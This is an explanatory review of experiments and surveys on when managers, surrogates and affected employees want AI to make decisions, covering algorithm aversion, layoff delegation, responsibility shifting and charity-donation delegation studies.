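# Who wants AI to decide: the preferences of decision-makers and of the people affected

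## The people who decide and the people affected

Companies, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, and sometimes let it decide outright. People with the authority to make a decision can choose whether to hand it over to AI, while the people affected usually have no say in that choice. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied both groups in experiments and surveys, and found that they do not always want the same thing.

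Suppose a manager has one bonus to award among five employees and may let an AI system choose the recipient. The manager is the decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to decide and therefore to hand the decision to AI. The five employees are affected persons, who bear the consequences of a decision made by someone else or by AI. If the manager falls ill and a colleague stands in, the colleague is a surrogate decision-maker, as is a relative who decides for an unconscious patient. Someone who reads about the case in a newspaper and thinks the manager was wrong to use AI is an outside observer with nothing at stake. An employee who wins the bonus and lets an AI agent invest it is deciding only for themselves, and both has the authority and bears the consequences.

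The surrogate's position is the least clear of these. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future medical care, points out that policy expects surrogates to follow the patient's wishes, but human surrogates under stress or conflict often reinterpret or override them. A surrogate who turns to AI may therefore be expressing their own preference or guessing at the patient's.

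### Delegation, advice and hybrid decisions

A manager who asks an AI system to rank candidates and then picks one is taking advice, while a manager who lets the system's pick take effect has delegated the decision. Hybrid decisions fall between these two, with AI doing part of the work and a person keeping some authority. For example, the system might narrow the list to two candidates, or choose one whom the manager can veto.

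People's answers change with how decisions are divided between people and AI. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. But in the experiment behind *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), adding a person to an automated process lowered accuracy while raising uptake. If a survey question about "using AI" doesn't specify how decisions are divided, readers can easily mistake approval of AI advice for approval of delegation.

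### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to let an algorithm decide even when it performs at least as well as a person. The term goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which tested a statistical model, years before today's AI agents. In the first study, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. They earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

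Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform, and even the 610 who saw the model do better tended to avoid it. Seeing the model's small errors consistently lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

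The original finding on algorithm aversion was about how people react after seeing a machine err. Participants who had not seen the model at work trusted it more than they trusted the human forecaster. Later writers used the term more broadly. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions from the literature in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They found that some researchers reserve the term for people who reject an algorithm they know to be better, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms.

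Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray applied the idea to ethics in 2018. For *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, they asked online participants in the United States and Canada how permissible it was for a machine or a human to make decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. On a five-point scale, life-and-death driving decisions scored 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. The gap was smaller when participants read that a risky operation had saved a child. The decision to operate scored 3.43 when a doctor had made it and 2.71 when a computer system had. Bigman and Gray attributed much of the gap to the perception that machines cannot fully think or feel. Their participants were outside observers who had no decision to delegate and would not be affected by a machine's decision.

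### The comparison problem

Results like these are hard to compare because people in different roles are usually choosing between different things. A manager compares AI with their own judgement, while an employee compares it with the manager. If the manager rejects AI and the employee would welcome it, they may still have the same opinion of the system. The manager may think it is better than most managers but worse than themselves, and the employee may think it is better than this manager. The disagreement might disappear if the manager were asked to choose between AI and a random colleague to award the bonus.

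| Role | Usual alternative to AI | The choice in the bonus example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Own judgement | I pick, or AI picks |
| Surrogate | Own judgement, used for someone else | I pick for the absent manager, or AI picks |
| Affected person | Another human | My manager picks, or AI picks |
| Outside observer | A human in a described scenario | Should a manager or AI be picking? |
| Person deciding only for themselves | Own judgement or a hired expert | I or an adviser invest my bonus, or AI does |

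In their fourth study, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their first with one main change: the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts instead of the chooser's own. People bet on the model more often than in the first study. The researchers urge caution about comparing separate experiments, but they suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Most decision-makers are in that position, but hardly any of the people affected by their decisions are.

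The preferences of people affected by a decision depend heavily on which human they expect to make it. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022) includes a scenario experiment in which 318 people chose between a human and an AI job interviewer. Of those who believed the humans would be biased in their favour, 19.3 per cent chose the AI, compared with 41.4 per cent of those who thought the humans might be biased against them. The AI was the same in both groups, so the difference came from the participants' view of the humans. Even in the second group, most participants preferred a human interviewer.

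*The Effects of Situational and Individual Factors on Algorithm Acceptance* (Utz, Wolfers and Göritz, 2021) is a cleaner test because it kept the case fixed and changed only the role. It asked 1,127 German adults to imagine either making a decision or being its target. Role made a significant difference only in the most morally loaded scenario, the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients. According to *Algorithms Aid Decision Making During Pandemic*, a press release from IWM, the German research institute where Utz works, people in that scenario were more willing to get a first assessment from an algorithm when they imagined being the physician than when they imagined being the patient. This is decent but limited evidence that roles can matter even when the options stay the same, since the roles were imaginary and getting a first assessment is well short of delegating the decision.

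Decision-makers also have motives that the people affected lack. They may delegate to feel, or be held, less responsible for the outcome (responsibility shifting), or keep a decision because they value making it themselves, even when delegating would produce better results (preference for autonomy).

### How researchers measure preferences

Most of the evidence comes from asking people what they think. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys. Another 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, in which researchers vary the details of a question from one respondent to the next. Asking people to rate scenarios is cheap, and researchers can place them in any role, including roles that nobody could ethically create in a laboratory. But respondents have nothing at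 stake when they rate a scenario. If the scenario doesn't state how accurate the AI is, they have to guess, and a low rating may then reflect doubt about the AI's competence more than objection to its authority.

In November 2020 Filiz and colleagues ran an incentivised experiment, in which choices affected real pay, with 143 students at a German university. Each student played a businessperson who could assign a service to an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success or to human experts with a 60 per cent chance. Success earned the student four euros, so choosing the experts meant giving up 40 cents on average, and 39 per cent did so. The share was 49 per cent when the service was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal case files, and 29 per cent when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Filiz and colleagues classify every choice of the experts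 as a behavioural anomaly, which seems too strong, because 40 cents is little money to give up to express a view about who should read a scan. The experiment also had no real patients or defendants. A draw from a pack of cards settled each outcome, and only the student's own money was at stake.

Asking about willingness to pay lets researchers compare preferences across quite different tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked US adults what they would pay for an automated version of various tasks. The median was $10 for a one-off service and $5 for a monthly subscription, and about 29 per cent of the one-off answers were zero. One answer was $200,000. Respondents did not have to pay these amounts, and even when people do pay, the method can misjudge how strongly they feel, because a rich person with a mild preference can outbid a poor person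 with a strong one.

Choices in real settings would be the best guide to people's preferences, but they are the hardest to get. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on stated preferences, which may not match what people do from moment to moment. The study instead recorded which role people took in a live task shared with an AI system. That is closer to real use, though researchers still set the task. Even in a workplace, a manager's use of AI may reflect orders from above or a shortage of time as much as any preference. The people affected are harder still to study because they often have no choice to make that could be observed, as when the company does not ask the five employees who should award the bonus.

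Ratings by affected people are often used as evidence of perceived legitimacy, which is their belief that a decision was rightfully made and deserves acceptance. Surveys can measure this belief, but it takes argument to establish normative legitimacy, which is whether the decision was in fact rightfully made. Legitimacy is most disputed when governments make the decisions. Perceptions can also depend on self-interest. The experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* (2024) showed that how fair people considered an AI decider, compared with a human one, depended on whether the decision had gone their way.

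### When one person holds both roles

Preferences are easiest to interpret when nobody else is involved, and the survey by Wheeler and colleagues comes close to that case. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 US adults, all with some experience of AI, about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person rated nine uses, one from each area. The main question was how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it for them, from none (0) to all (4).

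Answers spread across the whole scale: 16 per cent chose none and 15 per cent chose everything. Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, followed by workplace tasks (1.96) and physical health (1.95). Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and this was the strongest association in the analysis. People also tended to want more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Respondents also rated how far each task affected the well-being of people they cared about, and that rating had no independent association with how much they wanted to automate. This result is suggestive for the question of who should decide about whom, although few of the tasks involved deciding another person's fate.

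The survey's main question compares AI with doing the task oneself. Separate questions asked how much respondents trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team with the same task. The AI agent scored lowest, at 3.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.41 for the human worker and 3.43 for the team. Someone can trust a professional more than an AI agent and still give the task to the agent, because the realistic alternative is doing it themselves.

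Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", with AI doing much of the work and a human making the final decision. The open-ended answers support this only in part. People asked for some kind of assistance in about two thirds of the answers and asked AI to carry out the task in nearly half, but they explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 per cent. They may take that right for granted when the task is their own. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, with 62 per cent having a positive view of AI and more than half using language models at least daily.

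*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on how people weigh having the final say against getting a better result. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the samples described in the paper add up to 631.) Everyone chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each either left the participant with the final say (advice, in the terms used above) or acted automatically (delegation), and the promised benefit of each was either high or low. Participants marked their choice on a scale from 1, definitely the expert, to 7, definitely the algorithm, so an average of 4 meant no preference either way.

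| Experiment | Benefit on offer | Average choice (4 = neutral) | Variation explained by benefits (algorithm's, expert's) | Variation explained by control (algorithm's, expert's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment, 211 people | 3% or 21% return | 3.75 | 25.5%, 20.1% | 1.4%, 2.0% |
| Investment of a real £1, 210 people | 3% or 21% return | 4.09 | 24.8%, 21.4% | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service, 210 people | 75% or 95% accurate match | 3.5 | 10.1%, 7.5% | 14.8%, 13.3% |

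In the two investment experiments, people chose the option with the better return and showed no significant preference for human or machine. Control over the final decision mattered a little when the investment was imaginary and had no detectable effect when it was real. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy. Participants leaned towards the algorithm when only the algorithm left them the final say (5.55), and firmly towards the human matchmaker when only the human did (2.22). When control was equal, they slightly favoured the human.

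Schaap and Bosse argue from this that algorithm aversion should no longer be treated as a general default. The evidence for that is fairly good, at least for people who know how well each option performs. The evidence on how much people will give up to keep control is weaker. The imaginary investors were committing a tenth of their monthly income, while the real ones had a pound, and the good return was only 18 pence more than the bad one. Control may have stopped mattering to the real investors because so little was at risk. The contrast with dating also depends on the performance gaps the researchers chose, because a sevenfold difference in returns is a much bigger inducement than a rise in accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent. And the dating experiment had no version with real consequences.

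In all three experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was an expert whom the participant had never met, which is the kind of alternative that affected people usually face. Participants could not do the investing or the matchmaking on their own. The results are therefore weak evidence about managers who are confident of choosing well alone, and somewhat better evidence about the employees, although these participants, unlike the employees, got to choose.

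## Choosing whom to lay off

Elena Freisinger and Sabrina Schneider, management researchers at universities in Germany and Austria, studied both decision-makers and the people affected when a company closes a site and has to choose which employees to lay off. They ran one experiment for each role and conducted a set of interviews. They presented the work at a conference as *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021) and published the journal version as *Decoding decision delegation to artificial intelligence* (2024).

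### Managers and their stand-ins

In the experiment on decision-makers, participants imagined having to choose which employees to dismiss at a closing site. Some were choosing as part of their own job, while others were surrogate decision-makers, filling in for a colleague who had fallen ill. The experiment mainly measured how willing they were to leave the choice to an AI system trained to make rationally optimal decisions. According to stol.it, a news site in South Tyrol, about 58.5 per cent of those choosing as part of their own job were willing to delegate, compared with 49.3 per cent of the surrogates.

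Regular managers and stand-ins in the experiment were all choosing which other people would lose their jobs, and they differed only in whether the task was their own or someone else's. Press accounts have muddled this comparison. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), from Schneider's current university, FHV, misleadingly contrasts people who "make decisions for themselves" with people who decide on behalf of others.

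The wording matters because anyone who takes FHV's summary literally will think that Freisinger and Schneider contradicted a finding about delegation to humans that they did not test. In *Trusting machines with morality*, the economists Hüholt and Szech (2026) review research on such delegation that compares deciding for oneself with deciding for others. They report that people are more likely to hand over a choice when it affects someone else, especially if all the options are bad.

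FHV's explanation for stand-ins' greater reluctance to delegate is that people acting on someone else's behalf put responsibility towards third parties first. That can't be a full explanation, since the regular manager has the same responsibility towards the same employees. But stand-ins are also acting for an absent colleague. They may feel that the colleague entrusted the task to them personally and that they have no right to pass it on. They may expect to have to explain the list when the colleague returns. Or they may have less need of relief, because they can already tell themselves that the unpleasant task was really someone else's.

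All three explanations would apply equally if the stand-in could pass the task to another person. Although the question in the experiment was about AI, the result could have more to do with a general reluctance to pass on someone else's task than with any particular doubt about machines.

The gap is also modest, at 9 percentage points, and about half of each group was willing to delegate, though both FHV and stol.it describe the influence of role as strong. Neither the abstract nor the news report gives the number of participants. If the answers were a simple yes or no, a gap of this size would need about 225 people in each group to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

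The result should not be applied to families in hospitals, because a patient's relative stands in for the person whose life is at stake. The stand-in at the closing site takes the manager's place and has no duty to follow the wishes of the people on the list.

### Do managers delegate dismissals to avoid blame?

According to Hüholt and Szech's summary of the interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating the layoff decision was relief from responsibility. If that is their motive, managers should be more willing to delegate dismissals than more pleasant decisions. Freisinger and Schneider's scenario involved only dismissals, so it could not test this.

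In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) compared dismissals with promotions in an online experiment modelled on the original work on algorithm aversion. Between March and May 2018, 288 people in Germany, mainly graduate students and young professionals, took part. They imagined being the chief information officer of a large company and used eight pieces of information about each of ten software engineers to predict how well the engineers would perform as consultants. Some participants were told that engineers who scored above an unknown threshold would be promoted, and others that engineers who scored below it would lose their jobs.

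Before making their predictions, participants could choose to use an algorithm's forecasts instead of their own. Better forecasts improved their chances of winning a gift voucher worth up to €75. Some had already watched the algorithm make ten practice forecasts and seen how far off each one was. The algorithm was about as accurate as the participants, with an average error of 20.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 20.7 for theirs.

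Only 66 of the 288 participants, or 23 per cent, delegated to the algorithm.

| Decision | Delegated without seeing the algorithm perform | Delegated after seeing it perform |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Dismissals | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Watching the algorithm lowered the overall rate of delegation from 30 to 15 per cent. The type of decision mattered much less. Participants delegated dismissals in 25 per cent of cases and promotions in 21 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When Maasland and Weißmüller accounted for participants' confidence in human and machine forecasts, the effect of decision type reversed but was still not statistically significant.

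The evidence on blame is too weak to support Maasland and Weißmüller's conclusion that algorithm aversion dominates blame avoidance. Their estimate is consistent with dismissals lowering the odds of delegation by more than a quarter or more than doubling them. The task also gave participants little to be blamed for, so choosing names for a redundancy list would feel quite different. Participants estimated scores for fictional engineers, and a threshold they had not set determined who would be dismissed.

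The low rate of delegation also has more than one possible explanation. The algorithm was hardly any better than the participants, so they gave up almost nothing by making their own forecasts, and some may have wanted to do the task themselves. Each additional point of confidence in the algorithm, on a five-point scale, went with about 2.5 times the odds of delegating, and each additional point of confidence in human forecasts went with less than half the odds. But participants rated their confidence after making the choice, so some may have chosen ratings that justified it.

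This 23 per cent is not directly comparable with the roughly half of Freisinger and Schneider's participants who would delegate, because the experiments differ in too many ways. Freisinger and Schneider asked participants about their willingness to let a system trained to make optimal decisions choose whom to dismiss, and their answers had no consequences. Maasland and Weißmüller's participants had a small prize at stake, and the task they could delegate was forecasting, which they could do about as well themselves.

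### What the people affected would accept

In their other experiment, Freisinger and Schneider asked participants whether they would accept dismissal decisions in four scenarios, which varied whether the decision came from a human or AI. Three published accounts of the result seem to disagree. According to the abstract, reprinted in TU Ilmenau's *Neue Journalveröffentlichung im European Management Journal*, affected people "do not generally prefer humans to AI". Hüholt and Szech report that affected people favoured human decision-makers in non-surrogate contexts, where the responsible manager makes the decision. stol.it reports that 36 per cent accepted the AI's decisions, which it treats as a considerable share.

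The abstract and Hüholt and Szech's summary are compatible if the four scenarios varied both whether a human or AI made the decision and whether the human role belonged to the regular manager or a stand-in. Affected people would then have preferred a human when the regular manager was in charge but shown no clear preference when a stand-in was, and "not generally" would mean "not in every context". This is the most likely reading, but it is an inference from two short summaries.

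It would also make sense from an employee's point of view. A regular manager may know who trained the new recruits or kept a difficult client. A stand-in may know little beyond what is in the personnel files, which AI can also process. As with the job interviews described earlier, AI's appeal depends on which human it would replace.

It is harder to tell whether the figure of 36 per cent comes from the experiment or the interviews. The news report gives it straight after describing the experiment, but explains it with comments from the interviews and then adds that 56 per cent of people in those interviews rejected the AI's decisions. The two figures add up to 92 per cent, which would fit a single group of interviewees in which a few were undecided. If so, the 36 per cent is not a result of the experiment.

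Even if the figure did come from the experiment, it would mean little without the matching figure for human decisions, because people tend to dislike dismissals whoever makes them. If 40 per cent had accepted a human's decision, 36 per cent for AI would mean that people accepted the two almost equally, but if 80 per cent had, it would be a clear rejection of AI.

Putting the two experiments together on this reading gives the following picture.

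| Who is responsible for the choice | Willing to delegate it to AI | Preference of affected people |
|---|---|---|
| The regular manager | 58.5% | A human |
| A stand-in for a sick colleague | 49.3% | Probably no clear preference |

Regular managers are more willing than stand-ins to let AI decide whom to lay off, but employees would rather have a human decide when their regular manager is in charge. They seem to mind less whether a stand-in or AI chooses.

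### Fair or heartless

In the interviews, people who accepted AI's decisions said AI was fair and better than humans at analysing large amounts of data, which they thought would lead to better-informed and more rational choices. They also saw it as a relief for managers. People who rejected AI's decisions called them "heartless". They doubted that AI could judge what a dismissal means emotionally and objected that it could not take responsibility for the consequences, which they expected a human decision-maker to do personally.

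People may see AI as both fair and heartless because they believe it has no emotions, and so cannot favour a friend or feel sorry for anyone. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. People who received an unfavourable decision thought AI was fairer than a human, and their belief that AI is unemotional helped to explain this. Reminding participants that AI can be biased narrowed the difference in perceived fairness. The decisions included the outcome of a dispute during an internship and the allocation of resources at work, which are much less serious than losing a job.

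In three other experiments on workplace decisions, described by CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, people reacted more negatively to AI than to a human manager. Nearly 700 online participants imagined that one or the other was deciding on their promotion or performance review. They reported lower commitment to their employer when AI was deciding. Sungwoo Choi, one of the researchers, suggests that employees feel dehumanised when a system treats their characteristics as numbers.

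Part of the disagreement may come from whether the decision is good or bad news for the employee. Newman, Fast and Harmon found in 2020 that people considered algorithmic personnel decisions less fair than human ones for both promotions and layoffs, but Maasland and Weißmüller note that the gap was smaller for layoffs. That fits with the finding that AI compares better with humans when people are judging a decision that goes against them. Employees may therefore object less to AI in layoffs than in many other decisions, even though layoffs are among the most serious. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from people imagining a dismissal, and they may react differently to a real one.

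A more accurate or less biased system would not answer the complaint about responsibility. According to Hüholt and Szech, people were attracted to delegation mainly because it relieved them of responsibility. Managers and employees can therefore agree that AI has this effect and still disagree about whether to use it, because the same effect leaves employees without someone to hold to account. A company could name a manager who must explain and defend every dismissal that AI selects, but that would take away much of the relief that made delegation appealing.

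### How far the two roles can be compared

The two experiments may not show that managers and employees disagree, because the two groups answered different questions. Managers said whether they would hand over a choice, while employees said whether they would accept a choice that someone or something else had already made. An employee might want a human to draw up the layoff list and still accept an AI's list as legitimate, or might want AI to draw it up and then refuse to accept being on it.

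A better test would randomly assign people to imagine being the manager or an employee and ask everyone whether the manager or AI should choose whom to lay off. Utz and colleagues asked people in different roles the same question about other kinds of decisions, and their answers seldom differed by role. This is a reason not to assume that managers and employees would answer very differently about layoffs.

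All the layoffs were also hypothetical, which limits what can be concluded from the managers' answers. Relief from responsibility matters only to people who feel that responsibility, and nobody in the experiment had to face a dismissed colleague. Real guilt might push more managers towards AI, while having to defend the list to a court or a trade union might push them away from it. This is less of a problem for the comparison between regular managers and stand-ins, because both groups imagined the same closure and answered the same question. The comparison is reasonable evidence that standing in for someone makes people somewhat less willing to delegate, at least by their own account.

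### Layoffs in practice

Some managers already use AI for these decisions. ResumeTemplates.com, a company that offers CV templates, surveyed 1,000 US managers in July 2026 for *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026). All of them used AI at work and managed people at companies with more than 500 employees, so the results do not describe managers in general. Of these managers, 59 per cent used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 24 per cent did so often or all the time.

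Most of that could be advice, but HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that 43 per cent of the managers at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised. The other 57 per cent would never do so. As in Maasland and Weißmüller's experiment, more confident managers were more likely to delegate. Among those who were confident about AI's layoff decisions, 80 per cent sometimes let it run unsupervised, compared with 52 per cent of those who were only somewhat confident. Some 91 per cent of managers said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but they can do that only if they review the recommendations.

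The survey also gives reason to doubt the interviewees' belief that AI would be fair. Among managers who used AI for layoffs, 31 per cent had it consider frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14 per cent had it consider age. US law prohibits discrimination based on age, disability or protected medical leave. Fifty-eight per cent of the managers could not confirm whether their company had tested the AI for bias, and another 23 per cent said that it had not. An AI system may be free of personal grudges, but it can still put an employee who has been ill on the layoff list if a manager tells it to count sick days.

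## Handing a moral choice to AI

People interviewed about layoffs said the main attraction of letting AI choose was relief from responsibility, but their answers didn't affect anyone's job. Economists have looked for the same motive in experiments where the choice has real consequences, such as a donation to a charity that saves children's lives. Such experiments are still unusual, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026).

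### Shifting responsibility to other people

Leaders were handing unpleasant decisions to others long before AI. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to someone else, and tests whether it works. Groups of four students in Zurich played a game with 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and the second player and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave this choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unequal split. In some sessions, one of the remaining two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

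These punishers took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose the unequal split directly, but only 1.31 from one who delegated to a second player who then chose it. In that case they took 3.96 from the second player. When punishment was possible, 20 of 36 first players delegated, compared with 6 of 35 when it was not. Under the threat of punishment, first players who delegated earned about a point more on average than those who chose either split directly. The groups were small, but the pattern held when other students played the game ten times in a row, and they delegated more as they gained experience. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that decision-makers escaped some blame even when they delegated to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes.

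People also shift responsibility when nobody will punish them. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham asked people to imagine booking a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss. Participants were more likely to leave the booking to an office manager when it was for the boss, especially if all the hotels were poor, according to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'*. They delegated most when the boss would know who had chosen, which suggests they feared blame. But they still delegated more for a boss who would never find out than for themselves. Steffel's explanation is that people dislike the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome. People can have the same motive when choosing for themselves. *Delegating Decisions*, by Steffel and Williams, reports eight experiments in which people handed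 over difficult choices to avoid regret, regardless of how expert the other person was.

On this evidence, AI should be a poor way to avoid responsibility. Steffel's participants delegated only to people with the authority to take responsibility, and avoided passing choices to junior colleagues. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which the first player could delegate to a die. When the die produced the unequal split, the first player lost 2.98 points, less than for choosing that split directly but more than twice as much as for delegating to a person. If people see AI as similar to a die or a junior colleague, they should prefer to delegate to a human.

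### One child or seven

Hüholt and Szech found the opposite in two online experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. By default, each participant's donation of $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both charities mainly help children under five who might otherwise die. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' own pay.

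Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the choice to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to a randomly picked participant, whose own choice would then apply. They learned nothing about how the AI worked or who the other participant was. If they delegated, they would never find out which charity received the money.

The first experiment involved 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The second involved about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, in samples representative of each country by age and gender. The donation was real for about half of them, as in the first experiment. The others only said what they would do if they faced the choice.

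| Experiment | Delegated when offered AI | Delegated when offered another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First, real donation | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Second, both versions combined | 27.8% | 18.3% |

The preference for AI over another participant did not differ significantly between the two countries or by age, gender or ethnicity. Hüholt and Szech also tested whether people avoided delegating to a person because they did not want to burden a stranger. In a further experiment with 592 Americans, they told some participants that the other person had already chosen and had nothing more to do. This reassurance made almost no difference, as 11.6 per cent delegated with it and 11 per cent without it. Among those offered AI, 18.6 per cent delegated.

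Despite the difference, most people in every group kept the decision. Some may have done so without much wanting it, because keeping it did not require them to act. If they did nothing during the 20-second countdown that followed, the money went to the malaria charity. In the second experiment, 59 per cent of the Germans and 65 per cent of the Americans who kept a real decision ended up with that default, while fewer than half of the students in the first experiment did. The default does not prove indifference, since some students who had chosen the malaria charity gave considered reasons for preferring mosquito nets. But delegation rates do not count people who avoided an active choice by keeping the decision and letting the countdown run out.

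People who found the choice hard were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who rated it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who rated it very easy. Indifference is therefore unlikely to explain most of the delegation. Hüholt and Szech had also expected more delegation when the choice was more unpleasant. In the first experiment, they told some participants they were choosing which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The share delegating to AI barely changed, from 17.7 to 16.2 per cent. The share delegating to a person rose from 4.5 to 9 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

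### Did AI relieve people of responsibility?

Hüholt and Szech argue that people used AI to shift responsibility, and that they talked themselves into thinking well of it in order to do so. This is easy because hardly anyone knows how good AI is at moral decisions. Someone who lets AI decide about a donation can believe that it will choose better, whereas there are few respectable reasons for leaving the decision to a stranger. The self-deception matters because a manager who needs to believe in a system will not check it carefully.

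The hypothetical version of the choice was meant to test the first part of this argument. People have no responsibility to escape when nothing will happen, so they should delegate more when the donation is real. Delegation to AI did rise by 3.8 percentage points, but delegation to a human fell by 4.7 points, which Hüholt and Szech had not predicted. They suggest that when a decision is real, people feel that if a human is to make it, they should do it themselves, and that AI does not trigger this feeling because it is a different kind of procedure. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. More than half of the widening gap between delegation to AI and to humans came from people becoming less willing to delegate to a human stranger.

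The two versions also differed in the effort required to keep the decision. Participants who kept the real decision had to pick a charity, while those in the hypothetical version knew they would never have to pick one, even if they said they would keep the decision. Some people may have delegated the real decision to avoid that effort. This cannot explain why delegation to humans fell, but it could account for some of the modest rise in delegation to AI.

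Hüholt and Szech take participants' own ratings as a sign that delegating to AI relieves people of more responsibility than delegating to a human, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. They combined five-point ratings of how responsible people wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how far they felt obliged to decide. When the alternative was a human stranger, people who delegated scored 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision. When the alternative was AI, the gap was 0.24 points larger. But the estimates imply that people who delegated had almost the same average score in both cases, 3.13 with AI and 3.21 with a human. Most of the 0.24-point increase came from people who kept the decision, who scored 4.13 when the alternative was AI and 3.97 when it was a human.

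The ratings compare people who delegated with people who did not, so they do not measure whether the same person felt less responsible after delegating. People who wanted little responsibility in the first place were probably more likely to delegate, and Hüholt and Szech accept that they cannot tell whether the low sense of responsibility or the delegation came first. If more of these reluctant people delegated to AI than to a stranger, those who did not delegate would score higher on average when the option was AI, as they did.

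People who feel less responsible are not necessarily held less responsible by others, and nobody in the donation experiments could blame or punish a participant. Findings on how others react are mixed. In *Hiding behind machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that delegating to a machine protected people from punishment better than delegating to a person. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people assign a human more responsibility for a bad moral outcome if the human's teammate was AI. Advice from AI seems to have a similar effect. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who judged a decision-maker shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI one.

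### Convenient beliefs about AI's ability

The evidence on beliefs is better, because participants in the second experiment were randomly assigned to be offered either AI or a human delegate, and to make either a real or a hypothetical donation. After their choice, they all rated three statements from 1 to 5: that AI could choose better than they could between two such donations, that they were confident it would choose well, and that AI can make good moral decisions. People offered AI gave an average rating of 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, while those offered a human delegate averaged 2.47 in both cases. Random assignment should have made the groups' initial opinions the same on average, so the offer of AI must have raised the ratings.

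People offered AI also rated its capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt slightly higher when the donation was real (1.83 compared with 1.70). Their ratings of its capacity to think and plan did not change. Bigman and Gray had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they believe machines cannot feel, so someone who wants to hand the choice to AI would benefit most from softening that belief.

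These shifts are small, and the averages stay below the midpoint of the scale, so most people did not conclude that AI is good at moral decisions. But opinions were sharply divided. Hüholt and Szech's estimates imply that people who delegated to AI rated it at about 3.5, while those who were offered AI and kept the decision rated it at about 2.4, the same as those who were offered a stranger and kept the decision. The minority who delegated acted in line with their stated opinion of AI, though they gave that opinion only after delegating.

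A self-serving motive would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable inference that the AI was fit for the task. Participants offered AI had just learned that a university was prepared to let it direct money meant to save children's lives. They could infer that someone competent had judged it suitable, especially when the money was real. Participants offered a human had no such information. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some people about the AI and the real donations but give them no chance to delegate. These people would have no decision to justify, so if their ratings also rose, the inference would be the better explanation.

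People offered AI might also have been justifying their choice, as people do with any choice. Participants rated only AI, so it is unknown whether those who delegated to a stranger came to think better of strangers.

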